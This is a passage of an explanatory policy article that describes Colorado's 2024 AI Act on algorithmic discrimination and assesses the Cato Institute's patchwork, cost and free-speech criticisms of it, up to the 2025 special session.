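# The Cato Institute's criticism of the Colorado AI Act (SB 24-205)

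## What Colorado's 2024 AI law required, and who at Cato wrote about it

The Colorado AI Act, Senate Bill (SB) 24-205, was a 2024 state law on artificial intelligence systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan, a home or medical care. Writers at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, objected to this kind of state AI regulation because they expected it to split a national market among differing sets of rules, prevent too much innovation and intrude on free speech. The law never took effect, as the law firm ZwillGen noted in *Colorado Pares Back Its AI Act* (2026). According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026), Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, on May 14, 2026, and it is due to take effect on January 1, 2027.

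The Colorado legislature passed SB 24-205 on May 8, 2024, the last day of its session, and Polis signed it on May 17, setting out his reservations in a signing statement. Its Senate sponsor, Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez, a Denver Democrat, worked on the text with Connecticut state senator James Maroney. The privacy group EPIC reported in *Colorado is first state to pass broad AI legislation* (2024) that the two states' bills were nearly identical, but Connecticut's died in the lower house after its governor threatened a veto. Utah had enacted an AI law in March 2024, but Colorado's went further. The National Association of Attorneys General's *A Deep Dive into Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act* identifies its general duty of care as the first that any state had imposed on the makers and users of AI systems.

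### What the law covered

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) defines a consequential decision as one with a "material legal or similarly significant effect" on whether a Colorado resident gets education, employment, financial or lending services, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services, or on their cost or terms. A decision to offer a loan at a worse rate can therefore fall under the definition, as can a decision to refuse the loan.

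A high-risk AI system is one that makes a consequential decision or is a "substantial factor" in making it. An AI output is a substantial factor if it assists in the decision and could alter the outcome. The statute expressly includes any prediction or recommendation about a person that a firm uses as a basis for deciding, so a scoring system is still covered when a manager reads the score and makes the final decision. The law excludes systems intended for a "narrow procedural task", a term it never defines. It also excludes a long list of ordinary software, from spreadsheets to spam filters, unless a firm uses that software as a substantial factor in a consequential decision.

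The law aimed to prevent algorithmic discrimination, which it defined as any condition in which use of an AI system results in "unlawful differential treatment or impact" that disfavors people because of age, disability, race, religion, sex or another protected characteristic. The word "impact" covers what lawyers call disparate impact, where a rule that looks neutral falls much harder on one protected group, whether or not anyone intended it. The word "unlawful" narrows the definition. Rice, Lamont and Francis (2024), in *The Colorado Artificial Intelligence Act*, a brief for the Future of Privacy Forum, thought Rodriguez might have wanted to apply existing civil-rights law to AI without expanding it. The summary from the attorneys general's association omits "unlawful" from the definition, which makes the law sound broader than its text. The definition exempted a firm's testing of its own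 system for bias. It also exempted the use of a system solely to widen an applicant pool to increase diversity or redress past discrimination, and this second exemption became contentious in 2026.

### What firms had to do

The law required developers, the firms that build or substantially modify a system, and deployers, the firms that use it on people, to take "reasonable care" to protect consumers from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination, a standard similar to the one in negligence law. Rice and colleagues contrasted it with bills in California and the District of Columbia that would have banned algorithmic discrimination outright. They expected liability under Colorado's law to depend on whether a firm's precautions were proportionate, given the circumstances and the standards of its industry, so a discriminatory result alone would not be enough to decide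 a case.

The remaining duties mostly involved extensive paperwork. A developer had to give each deployer a statement of the system's foreseeable uses and known harmful uses, a summary of the types of training data, an account of the system's limitations and bias testing, and instructions for monitoring it. It also had to post a public summary of its high-risk systems. If its testing showed that a system in use had caused or probably caused algorithmic discrimination, or if a deployer credibly reported such discrimination, the developer had at most 90 days to disclose the risk to the state attorney general and to all known deployers and other developers of the system. The Connecticut bill had no such reporting duty. Rice and colleagues recorded that industry groups disliked Colorado's reporting duty because a vendor is badly placed to discover what its customers are doing with a product.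 It may also be hard to tell a single biased outcome from an illegal pattern.

Deployers had to run a risk-management program, with named processes and personnel, that was reasonable in light of a recognized standard such as the AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They had to complete an impact assessment for each high-risk system, or group of comparable systems, every year and within 90 days of any substantial modification. The assessment covered the system's purpose, data, performance and discrimination risks, and the steps taken against those risks. Deployers had to keep it for at least three years after they last used the system. They also had to notify people before making a decision about them. If the decision went against someone, the deployer had to give that person the reasons, a chance to correct wrong data and an appeal,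 with human review where technically feasible. A deployer that discovered its system had caused algorithmic discrimination had 90 days to notify the attorney general.

Only the attorney general could enforce the law. If a firm had met its listed duties, the court would presume that it had used reasonable care unless the state proved otherwise. A firm that had violated the law had a defense if it could show that it had found and fixed the violation through user feedback it had invited, adversarial testing or internal review. It also had to show that it otherwise complied with NIST's framework and a companion international standard, or with a recognized equivalent. The act set no fine itself but classed violations as unfair trade practices under Colorado's consumer protection law, which carries penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, according to the National Association of Attorneys General.

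### A loan refused in Denver

Suppose a vendor sells a credit-scoring model to a Denver lender with 80 employees. The lender is a finance company, so it isn't covered by the provision that treated banks and credit unions as compliant if regulators already examined them under AI rules at least as strict as the act's. The model is a high-risk system under the act because the lender relies on its score when deciding on loans. The vendor is the developer and the lender is the deployer.

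The vendor gives the lender its documentation. The lender sets up a risk-management program, completes an impact assessment and describes the model on its website. When a woman applies for a car loan, the lender tells her, before it decides, that a high-risk AI system will play a part, what the system is for and how to contact the company. Her score is below the cutoff, and a loan officer turns her down. The lender must then give her a statement of the principal reasons, including how far the score contributed, what type of data the model processed and where the data came from. She learns that the model used rental payment records, checks hers and finds that two payments she made are recorded as missed. She can have the error corrected and appeal the decision to a person.

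So far the applicant has only benefited from the notice and appeal rules, and nothing amounts to discrimination. But if the lender's annual review finds that the model unlawfully rejects applicants of one national origin far more often than others with the same repayment history, the lender has 90 days to notify the attorney general. The statute did not require the lender to tell the vendor. If the lender does send the vendor a credible report, the vendor has 90 days to warn the attorney general and every other lender it knows is using the model.

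The attorney general could then demand the lender's impact assessment and the vendor's documentation, and either firm could invoke the presumption if it had done everything the act required. The applicant could not sue under SB 24-205, but she could still bring a claim under older civil-rights law. Rice and colleagues were unsure whether she could use what the firms had disclosed under the act to bring that claim.

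A lender with 30 employees could skip the risk-management program, the impact assessment and the website statement if it didn't train the model on its own data, used it only for purposes the vendor had disclosed, and made the vendor's own assessment available to consumers. It would still have to give the applicant notice, the reasons for its decision and a chance to appeal. A lender of any size that deliberately altered the model in a way that created a new foreseeable risk of discrimination would also become a developer, but it would have to produce a developer's documentation only if it supplied the model to an unaffiliated company.

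### Why supporters wanted it

In a statement published by the Colorado Senate Democrats, *Senate Approves Rodriguez's Bill to Establish Standards for Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Rodriguez argued that many algorithms "have biases baked in" and could easily produce discriminatory results in housing applications and hiring. *Colorado lawmakers consider landmark artificial intelligence regulations*, in the Kiowa County Press, gave two examples of such bias. Diagnostic software was less accurate for Black patients because the data behind it came mostly from white patients, and a hiring algorithm favored men because it picked up on words more common in men's résumés. Neither example names a Colorado company, so they show how bias can arise but are little evidence of how common it was in the state.

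Supporters also complained of secrecy. In remarks reproduced in the New Mexico Legislature's *Colorado's SB24-205*, an analyst at Consumer Reports said consumers were "totally in the dark" about the software that companies use to help choose tenants, set insurance or screen out job applicants. The digital-rights group EFF pointed to employers who use AI to assess job candidates' body language and tone of voice.

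Opponents replied that discrimination was already illegal. Senator Kevin Van Winkle, a Republican, made this point at a committee hearing on April 24, 2024, where, as The Colorado Sun reported, the bill advanced 3–2 on party lines. At the same hearing, Kouri Marshall of the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, urged lawmakers to strengthen existing civil-rights protections instead. He added that it is not always possible to pinpoint what caused an AI system's discriminatory outcome or who was responsible.

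Marshall offered this as a reason against the bill, but it also helps explain why supporters wanted it. Someone who does not know that software scored her has little reason to suspect discrimination, and if the firms involved struggle to trace a biased result, she is unlikely to manage it alone. Rice and colleagues wrote that most observers agreed civil-rights laws covered AI in theory, but that civil-rights experts considered those laws far behind the technology. SB 24-205 mainly added testing before the harm and disclosure after it. The Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group that defended the act, argued that it did not necessarily hold companies to a new or higher standard of liability, since federal agencies already took the view that existing law covered AI with a discriminatory impact.

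Some supporters thought the act too weak. EPIC regretted that individuals could not sue under it. Consumer Reports wanted the legislature to tighten the exclusion for narrow procedural tasks and the trade-secret exemption, which let companies withhold information.

### The Cato authors

Cato was founded in 1977, and its short profile, *Cato Institute*, lists its principles as "individual liberty, limited government, free markets and peace." Its main writer on state AI laws is Jennifer Huddleston, a senior fellow in technology policy. She trained as a lawyer, studies how emerging technology and the administrative state interact, and has testified before Congress and state legislatures, according to her Cato profile, *Jennifer Huddleston*. David Inserra, Cato's fellow for free expression and technology, previously spent four years on Meta's content policy teams, where he helped write and enforce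 the rules on hate speech, according to his Cato profile, *David Inserra*.

Joshua Levine, who does not work for Cato, was a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, another think tank, when Cato published his paper on June 10, 2025 (Cato Institute, 2025). He was scheduled to discuss it two days later with Huddleston, her Cato colleague Matt Mittelsteadt, and Tatiana Rice, lead author of the Future of Privacy Forum's brief on the Colorado law.

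Levine (2025) devoted one paragraph of *Opportunity Costs of State and Local AI Regulation* to Colorado's law and criticized it severely. He wrote that the law "embraces the precautionary principle", by which he meant prohibiting innovations until someone has demonstrated their safety. This overstates what SB 24-205 required. Firms did not need a license or official approval to release or use a system, and the act exempted research and pre-release testing, except testing under real-world conditions. Levine's next sentence, which said that developers and deployers had to identify and mitigate potential harms before they occurred, is closer to the text, because the act's requirements for impact assessments and risk-management programs included this. Levine placed the law in the category of state legislation that he considered the greatest potential threat to AI development, because it put burdens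 on the technology itself.

His paper ends with a notice that its views are the author's own and should not be attributed to the Cato Institute. Such notices are standard, but Cato's publications did differ on Colorado. In late 2024 the institute's magazine, *Regulation*, ran a much milder account of the same law. The article wrongly dates the act's passage to August. It credits Colorado with trying to promote responsible AI development while reducing the risk of discrimination, and treats the delayed effective date as a sign that the state was willing to adapt. It closes with the hope that "the laboratories of the states" will help to sort good policy from needless intervention. Levine called the same kind of experiment both a blessing and a curse, and discussed it under the heading "States as Mad Scientists".

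## 2024: the objection to differing state rules, and whether Colorado became a model

Two months after Polis signed SB 24-205, Cato published a briefing paper, *Artificial Intelligence Regulation Threatens Free Expression* (Inserra 2024), that did not mention Colorado. Inserra wrote mostly about federal and European policy, including President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and a Senate proposal to license AI companies. He expected regulation to restrict speech in two ways. Rules that only large companies could afford to follow would keep out new competitors, including any that might build AI tools more tolerant of controversial opinions. Governments would also push developers to suppress whatever officials considered misinformation or hate speech.

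Inserra mentions "algorithmic discrimination" in passing, in quotation marks, as one of the fears he saw behind Biden's order. He described it as a fear that AI threatened "particular views of equity, diversity, and justice." Colorado's definition was narrower, covering only unlawful differences in treatment or impact.

Inserra preferred that governments enforce existing law and leave the rest to competition, voluntary standards and outside certification. He thought competition would work well because someone who dislikes an AI tool can switch to another in a few clicks. A person choosing a chatbot can do that, but a loan applicant doesn't choose the model that scores her, and without the kind of notice Colorado's law required, she may not know it exists.

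In his only paragraph on the states, he warned that state and local governments could create a patchwork of differing and sometimes conflicting laws, and that a national firm would have to obey all of them. He wanted federal law to preempt, or displace, such laws.

The Cato Institute's *Artificial Intelligence*, an overview of state laws as of August 2024, criticized Colorado by name. It counted 31 states with some form of AI legislation, most of it narrow. At least 22 states had regulated deepfakes, 22 had created task forces or advisory councils, and 12 had restricted police use of facial recognition and similar tools. The paper said it was concerning that Colorado had passed "a significant regulatory regime for many aspects of AI". It named the law and a California bill, SB 1047, as the most notable examples of what it considered perhaps the most disruptive kind of state legislation.

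The two measures had less in common than this suggests. SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest AI models to adopt safety measures against misuse. Colorado's duties depended on whether a system helped make a consequential decision, regardless of the model's size.

The overview refers readers to a Cato blog post titled "Words to Fear" for a fuller account of the dangers. The quoted passage criticizes states for constraining business models, making developers responsible for downstream risks and "targeting technologies instead of harms", with SB 1047 as the example. The complaint about developers also fits SB 24-205 fairly well, since a vendor had to take reasonable care against discrimination that might arise only when a customer used its system. The complaint about technologies is weaker against Colorado's law because it named the harm it aimed to prevent, although the new duties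 would not have applied to a lender that discriminated with a paper checklist.

Thomas A. Hemphill, a professor of strategy and public policy at the University of Michigan, Flint, wrote the milder account of the law for *Briefly Noted* (2024), a section of short articles in Cato's magazine *Regulation*. Neither he nor Levine worked for Cato, so the contrast between their accounts is better evidence of what Cato was willing to publish than of disagreement among its staff. Hemphill traced SB 24-205 to a bipartisan working group of legislators from nearly 30 states. He suggested that the group write model legislation for other states to consider, which could have limited differences between state laws without action by Congress.

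### The patchwork argument

Critics of the law could quote Governor Polis, who wrote when he signed it that a patchwork of state regulation could "tamper innovation and deter competition in an open market" (presumably he meant "hamper"). Pelican Institute's *Rocky Mountain AI* reproduces part of his signing statement. He told legislators he was signing "with reservations" and hoped the law would further a national conversation. Rinehart (2024), in *The Lurking Dangers in State-Level AI Regulation*, thought he should have vetoed it.

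Polis's support for the argument had limits. He called the law's guardrails, limitations and long timeline "adequate for me to sign this legislation today", as quoted in R Street Institute's *Colorado Opens Door to an AI Patchwork as Congress Procrastinates*. He still wanted changes before the law took effect. A month later, at the urging of Colorado businesses, he issued a joint statement with Rodriguez and Attorney General Phil Weiser on balancing consumer protection with growth in the state's technology industry, according to Reed Smith's *Colorado's hesitation in pioneering AI regulation mirrors similar hesitation*.

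Huddleston (2025), in *Comments of Jennifer Huddleston in response to Request for Information*, later set out Cato's case more fully for the Justice Department and the National Economic Council. Together with the 2024 overview, her comments give an argument with four premises:

1. AI products cross state lines, so one state's law affects companies and customers in others.
2. If Congress does not act, states will adopt different rules, some of which will conflict.
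3. Every additional set of rules costs money, and small firms are the least able to pay.
4. The most restrictive state's rules can become national policy in practice, because their effects reach well beyond its borders.

Huddleston concluded that Congress should make any rules needed for interstate uses of AI. States would keep control of matters inside their borders, such as how their own agencies and police use the technology.

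The first premise fits some AI businesses better than others. In *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, a study of how Congress handled earlier technologies, Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025) accepted that the market for foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind many AI products, is national. Developing these models has high up-front costs, and developers sell much the same product everywhere. But they thought states were well placed to regulate many uses of AI, including systems that evaluate mortgage applications.

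SB 24-205 covered both developers of AI systems and the businesses that use them, called deployers. The Denver lender in the example had duties concerning its decisions about Colorado residents, and a lender in Ohio with no Colorado customers could have ignored the law. Differing state rules would affect the vendor more because it sells the same scoring model in many states. If another state had demanded a different bias test, the vendor might have had to run both. The patchwork argument is therefore stronger against Colorado's rules for developers than against its rules for deployers. Yet the revisions that Hemphill said were under discussion in 2024 would have focused the law more on developers, to spare the smaller companies that use their systems.

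Huddleston relied heavily on data privacy laws to support the second and third premises. More than 19 states had passed comprehensive ones, which is good evidence that states will legislate separately when Congress does not. A small business can fall under such a law without being located in the state if enough of its customers live there. Her largest cost figure, a projection that the "current patchwork" of privacy laws would cost the economy over $1 trillion by 2032, is less useful. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology-policy think tank, published it in January 2022, so it could not have measured the laws in force when she wrote, and it was not about AI.

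Cato's Matthew Mittelsteadt gave a more concrete account of how state rules might clash. In *Testimony re Bills Related to Artificial Intelligence*, he told Massachusetts legislators that experts had not agreed on how to define or evaluate AI, so states that required companies to publish information about their products would probably demand inconsistent measurements. A consumer in Fall River, on the state line, might see a service labeled "AI" on one block and "not AI" a few streets away. Too many such labels could leave people less informed. This worry is reasonable for public labels and safety ratings, but it applies less to the notices Colorado required before and after a decision, because those told one person about one decision.

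The second and fourth premises are in some tension. If every company follows the strictest state's rules everywhere, it faces one demanding standard instead of 50 different ones. Both problems can still occur together, since one state may be strictest on testing and another on disclosure, or two states may impose requirements that no single product can meet. But a critic who predicts both has to explain which requirements would conflict, and neither the 2024 overview nor Huddleston's comments gave an example involving Colorado's law.

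The history of car emissions shows that industries can sometimes manage a few differing rules. As Fu and Phillips-Robins recounted, California set the first limits in the early 1960s, and carmakers asked for national standards only when New York, Pennsylvania and other states began considering their own. In 1967 Congress overrode state emissions rules but let California seek a waiver. Carmakers came to accept two standards but would not accept more.

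Supporters of state laws replied that states were acting because Congress had not. Hemphill noted that Congress had debated AI since ChatGPT's release in late 2022 but had enacted no significant legislation on AI transparency or safety. Polonetsky (2025), in *2025 May be the Year of AI Legislation*, expected the new Congress to prioritize online speech and child safety over AI. State lawmakers had introduced more than 700 AI-related bills in 2024.

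*Colorado’s AI law sparks regret*, from the R Street Institute, another free-market think tank, answers that the Constitution makes no exception for congressional inaction. States generally do not need one, because they can legislate on a subject until Congress displaces their laws, within constitutional limits on burdening interstate commerce. Those limits became an issue for Colorado in 2026. R Street's reply is stronger as a policy argument, because a state that regulates a national market may impose costs on people who had no vote in the matter, and Congress's failure to act does not remove those costs.

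Schneier on Security's *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI* (2025) argues that states can move quickly, try different rules to suit local needs and revise them as the technology changes. Cato's writers accepted part of this argument. Their 2024 overview welcomed state experiments with government uses of AI, limits on police surveillance and the removal of regulations that hold back the technology, but they objected to experiments that affected private companies doing business across state lines. Hiring and lending software is a hard case because the companies that make it often operate nationally, while states have long regulated the employers and lenders that use it.

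### Whether other states copied the law

Many people expected Colorado's law to spread. The Pelican Institute predicted in 2024 that it would influence other states' legislation, because states tend to take up bills that have succeeded elsewhere when there is no federal framework. Tech Policy Press' *The Coming Year of AI Regulation in the States* similarly forecast that the largest group of major AI proposals in the coming year would "more or less mimic" Colorado's. Hemphill reported that the multistate working group hoped for comprehensive bills in a dozen or more states in 2025.

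As forecast, legislators in other states introduced similar bills. R Street Institute's *How state AI regulations threaten innovation, free speech, and knowledge creation* lists California, Connecticut, Massachusetts, New Mexico, New York and Virginia among those states. But "model" is a slightly misleading word for Colorado's law, because SB 24-205 closely matched Connecticut's own SB 2. Colorado added the reporting duty and gave its attorney general the power to write rules for carrying out the law, as EPIC pointed out. Still, Colorado was mainly the first state to enact an approach that legislators in several states had developed together.

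Hemphill also saw Colorado's influence in California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024, but this is unconvincing because the bills were so different. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 that September, partly because it did not consider whether companies would use the AI models it covered in high-risk situations. Colorado's law was built around that question, so Newsom's objection, if anything, supported Colorado's approach.

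Two other states came closer to following Colorado. Virginia's legislature passed a similar bill, but Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed it in 2025. Texas legislators also started with a broad bill, and Fu and Phillips-Robins thought Texas had seemed the most likely state to follow Colorado. But the legislature narrowed the bill substantially before enacting it in June 2025. The final law clarified that existing antidiscrimination law applies to AI, banned the intentional use of AI to violate constitutional rights, and required state agencies to disclose their use of AI. It left out Colorado's extensive duties for private developers and deployers. Another major difference was its focus on intent, since Colorado's law also covered disparate impact.

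By September 2025, no other state had enacted a close copy of SB 24-205, according to Fu and Phillips-Robins. Huddleston wrote that month that New York, California and Texas had "considered such legislation as well". This was accurate but incomplete. Newsom had vetoed the California bill she cited, SB 1047, a year earlier, and legislators had narrowed the Texas bill she cited.

Kak and Myers-West, who lead the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, called the industry's complaint about a burdensome patchwork "not grounded in fact" and described the state rules as targeted and easy to administer. That description is hard to accept for Colorado's law, which requires annual assessments and risk-management programs. Fu and Phillips-Robins found that the feared conflict among state laws had not materialized but thought it still could, since legislators in California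 and Nebraska were considering new testing and audit requirements for systems that make consequential decisions.

Even though other states had not copied Colorado's law, it was still an open question whether Congress should override that one law. Fu and Phillips-Robins thought there was a case for overriding a single state's unusual rule if it was seriously flawed and likely to become the national standard. Their main example was a 2014 Vermont law requiring labels on genetically modified food. Connecticut and Maine had passed similar laws that would take effect if enough other states joined them, and about half the states had bills or ballot initiatives pending. Less than a month after Vermont's law took effect, President Obama signed a bill that replaced it with a much weaker federal standard. Colorado's law was unusually broad and had drawn reasonable criticism, including from the state's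 own governor, but Fu and Phillips-Robins saw little sign in 2025 that it was about to become the national standard.

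## 2025: the cost argument, the failed amendments and the delay

SB 24-205 was due to take effect on February 1, 2026, and Colorado's legislators had until then to make the changes Polis had wanted when he signed it. They made little progress. A state task force on AI offered no concrete solutions in its January 2025 report, according to the R Street Institute. Rodriguez introduced an amending bill, SB 25-318, on April 28, nine days before the legislative session ended.

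The bill would have postponed the most resource-intensive duties for about a year, until 2027, with further delays depending on a company's size. It would also have raised the threshold for the small-business exemption from 50 workers to 100. According to KUNC's *Attempt to tweak Colorado's first-in-the-nation artificial intelligence law is killed* (2025), this did not satisfy the industry. The Colorado Technology Association opposed the bill at a committee hearing on May 5 and asked for a delay until the end of 2026, while Rodriguez had planned to offer April 14. He asked the association's president, Brittany Morris Saunders, whether his bill was at least an improvement. She replied that if her board had thought so, it would have asked for amendments instead of opposing the bill.

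Some objections concerned the new bill's wording more than the original law. Jenifer Waller of the Colorado Bankers Association said the bill exempted anti-fraud software only if it played no part in consequential decisions, but widened the definition of such decisions to include denying someone a good or service. She feared that the law would cover every card payment a bank approved or refused. Kjersten Forseth, a lobbyist for the Colorado AFL-CIO labor federation, answered that the industry had received 90 percent of what it wanted but its members could not agree with each other.

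The committee voted 5–2 to shelve SB 25-318 at Rodriguez's request. Later that day Polis, Attorney General Weiser, Denver's mayor and three Democratic members of Congress sent a letter asking the legislature to delay the law until January 2027, to allow more time to make it "effective and implementable" (Draplin, 2025, *Lawmakers make no revisions to Colorado artificial intelligence law*). The letter came too late to revive the bill. The next day House Democrats tried to add a delay to an unrelated bill, The National Law Review reported, but Representative Brianna Titone, a sponsor of the original law, blocked it with a filibuster.

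Cato had no visible part in any of this. The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary For SB25-318* (2025) lists no witnesses from the institute, and Cato seems to have published nothing about the bill or the letter.

### Levine's opportunity-cost argument

The Cato Institute published its main paper of the year on state AI laws five weeks after SB 25-318 failed. Levine wrote about opportunity cost in the paper and did not discuss the bill. Opportunity cost is the value of what people give up when they use money, time or effort for one purpose instead of another. If a firm has a limited research budget, the opportunity cost of one project is the other projects it could have funded.

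Levine applied the idea to regulation. In the short run, a rule costs what the government and firms spend on carrying it out, plus the output they lose as a result. In the long run, the cost also includes the value of products that nobody develops because of the rule. Levine thought these losses could be especially large for AI because, like electricity or the steam engine, it is a general-purpose technology that improves production in many industries and makes further inventions easier. A restriction on AI can therefore hold back many industries at once, and a broad restriction will usually cost more than a narrow one.

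Levine expected some of the loss to come from businesses that decided AI tools weren't worth the compliance costs and legal risk. He also worried that rules would constrain AI before anyone knew what it could do. He expected requirements for audits and impact assessments to favor large companies, which can afford lawyers and can lobby over how officials write the rules. This last concern applies to Colorado, whose law required impact assessments. The law's small-business exemption would have helped some lenders and employers, but not a small company that developed AI systems.

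His data show that AI may be very valuable, but they provide little evidence of how much of that value a state law would destroy. He cited projections by Goldman Sachs and others that AI could raise global GDP by 2 to 10 percent within a few years, and called them "incredibly bullish" himself. As evidence of the effects of regulation, he compared the United States with the European Union. The seven largest American technology companies were worth 20 times as much as the seven largest in the EU. Of the world's 50 largest technology companies, 36 were American and three were European. American startups also raised 165 percent more venture capital in 2023.

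Levine considered European regulation "a key culprit". It may well have contributed, but the comparison can't show how much. Apple, Microsoft and Google were already dominant before the EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), took effect in 2018, and Europe also differs from the United States in its capital markets and languages.

The paper gives no estimate of what Colorado's law would cost. Besides his claim about the precautionary principle, Levine relied on complaints from others, citing a letter from dozens of Colorado startups and small businesses, and Polis's signing statement. He described Polis as concerned that the law "will deter" the technology industry, but Polis wrote only that he was concerned about the effect the law "may have" on the industry.

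Levine also grouped Colorado with Utah as the first states to regulate AI models, the kind of law that worried him most. Yet he disliked Colorado's law and recommended Utah's, which he praised for clarifying how existing rules apply to AI and for giving some companies relief from regulation. He also acknowledged that Utah's law did not create specific rules for models.

A larger problem is that many of the benefits he feared losing, such as factory robots, new medicines and early warnings of natural disasters, lay outside Colorado's law. The law covered decisions such as whether a Colorado resident gets a job or a loan, not the use of AI to design a drug or run a production line. AI tools for diagnosing patients are a better example because SB 24-205 covered health care decisions. Benefits are also lost when a biased score denies a qualified applicant a loan, since both the applicant and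 the lender lose out. Levine accepted that some regulation is worthwhile, but he did not try to estimate the losses from leaving such errors uncorrected.

He recommended that states first find out which harms existing law covers and where they have some advantage over the federal government. They could then use pilot programs and regulatory sandboxes, which exempt companies from certain rules while officials watch how a new product performs. He also suggested changing occupational licensing, land-use rules and other laws that slow the use of AI or the construction of data centers. These recommendations are reasonable for a state that has not yet legislated, but they were less helpful to Colorado, which needed to decide what to do about a law it had already passed.

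### The federal moratorium

Congress was meanwhile considering a much broader remedy. In May the House had approved a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws as part of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the Republican tax and spending bill, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *AI Regulation and Federalism*. Frazier and Thierer (2025) explained in *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* that the provision would have stopped states, cities and counties from enforcing such laws. SB 24-205 could have remained law but been unenforceable.

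Levine's paper took no position on the moratorium, but Huddleston argued for it in a June 12 Cato blog post, "Preventing the Patchwork Promotes Innovation". Cato had scheduled its forum on Levine's paper for the same day. In its description of the recording, Cato Event Podcast's *What Is the Opportunity Cost of State AI Policy?*, Cato warns that state proposals could disrupt advances in AI "even if there is strong federal policy" and asks whether state discussions might sometimes encourage innovation.

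In her September comments to the Justice Department, Huddleston argued that the moratorium would have let Congress debate AI policy without a costly patchwork developing in the meantime. States could still have enforced laws that apply to everyone, whether or not they use AI, so the woman refused a car loan in Denver could still have brought a discrimination claim. But Colorado could not have enforced the AI-specific rules requiring the lender to tell her about the software and explain its score.

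Polis also supported the moratorium, according to the full title of Reason Foundation's *Governor Polis signed Colorado's restrictive AI law*. In the Senate, Republicans Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn negotiated a version that would have lasted five years and exempted certain state laws. The deal collapsed, and on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep it, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy. The margin is a poor measure of opposition to preemption, since Cruz himself must have voted for removal.

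Weiser and Huddleston disagreed partly about timing. In *Attorney General Phil Weiser letter to Congress*, written later that year, Weiser accepted that differing state laws could impose "unnecessary and burdensome costs", and gave Colorado's rules on hiring software as an example. He wanted federal law to displace state law in most areas, provided that it protected consumers and let state attorneys general enforce it. But he wanted those protections in place first, and thought that states should repair bad laws in the meantime. Huddleston was willing to suspend state laws before Congress had agreed on a replacement. Her approach would have prevented conflicting rules sooner, but if Congress had remained deadlocked, state laws could have stayed suspended without a replacement for the full ten years.

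### The estimate of 40,000 lost jobs

In August the Common Sense Institute, a Colorado research group that describes itself as non-partisan and a leading voice for free enterprise, published an estimate for SB 24-205 itself. *Unintended Costs* (Young, McKennie and Hereford, 2025) projected that the law would reduce Colorado's employment by roughly 40,000 jobs and its economic output by nearly $7 billion in 2030.

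The paper assumed, without measuring compliance costs, that the law would raise production costs by 1 percent in finance, real estate, health care, education, insurance and legal services. It used REMI, a commercial model of regional economies, to calculate the effects on employment, investment and output. Health care accounted for more than 13,300 of the projected job losses, real estate for more than 11,000 and finance for nearly 10,000.

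Young and colleagues called the 1 percent figure "highly conservative". They chose it partly because they had little data and partly to show that even a small cost increase could do serious damage. The projection therefore shows what an increase of that size might do, but it provides no evidence that the law would cause one.

The 1 percent figure may have been too high. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute estimated that complying with a similar California law would cost about $20,000 per company in the first year, according to the Reason Foundation. A Colorado lender with 50 employees earning $99,316 each, the average in business and financial services, would have a payroll of nearly $5 million. The $20,000 would be about 0.4 percent of that payroll and a smaller share of the lender's total costs. Rinehart estimated the cost of staff time, so he may have missed expenses such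 as lawsuits or delayed products. Still, the institute applied its 1 percent to whole industries, including companies that did not use AI for consequential decisions.

The report also interpreted the law's coverage broadly. It counted AI that chooses which advertisements a person sees as making consequential decisions, although the statute's list of those decisions doesn't include advertising. The report's list of education tasks likely to be affected included teachers' use of "computers, audio-visual aids".

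The authors also expected higher costs to make Colorado companies less competitive, and thought some might relocate. But the law's duties depended largely on whether a decision affected a Colorado resident. A lender that moved from Denver to Salt Lake City would still have had to comply when considering applications from Coloradans, and a Denver lender would have had no such duties toward borrowers in Utah. Relocation might have appealed more to a software developer that could stop selling in Colorado.

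The $7 billion figure is also larger than the corresponding loss of GDP, which was just over $4 billion, because economic output includes the goods and services that businesses buy from one another and so counts some value more than once. The report assumed that Colorado's GDP would grow by $28 billion in 2026. If it grew by the same amount each year through 2030, the projected GDP loss would be about 3 percent of the total increase. The projected loss of 40,000 jobs looks more serious, since Colorado added only 22,100 jobs in 2024 and would need nearly two years to add that many at the same rate.

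Young and colleagues made a separate, even more speculative estimate that AI developers and the wider technology sector would lose up to 30,359 jobs. They started with a study that found the amount raised in an average venture capital deal fell 39.6 percent after the GDPR took effect. Applying that drop to Colorado's expected growth in venture capital gave a loss of 764 jobs. They reached the larger figure by assuming that the law would also reduce the whole technology sector's contribution to growth by about 40 percent, but gave no evidence for so large an effect.

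The report had better evidence that regulation can discourage new products. It cited a study, also used by Levine, that found the GDPR had halved the entry of new mobile apps shortly after it took effect. That should worry supporters of a law like Colorado's, although the GDPR restricted how most consumer software collected and used personal data, while SB 24-205 covered only particular kinds of decisions.

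The analysis left out most effects on consumers, so it did not count the benefit to someone who got a job or an apartment because a company had corrected a biased system. The report estimates some possible costs and cannot show whether the law would have done more harm than good.

Cato did not produce the estimate and does not appear to have used it. Levine's paper came out two months earlier, but Huddleston did not cite it in September. She relied on cost figures for privacy laws, including California's own estimate that initial compliance with its law could cost more than $55 billion.

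### The August special session

Polis called legislators back on August 21, mainly to close a $750 million gap in the state budget, but he also asked them to reconsider the AI law. The state's budget director thought the law would cost the government $2.5 million to $5 million a year to implement, and Polis suggested as much as $6 million, according to Taft's *Colorado Gives Businesses Breathing Room Before AI Act Takes Effect*. Even $6 million was less than 1 percent of the budget gap.

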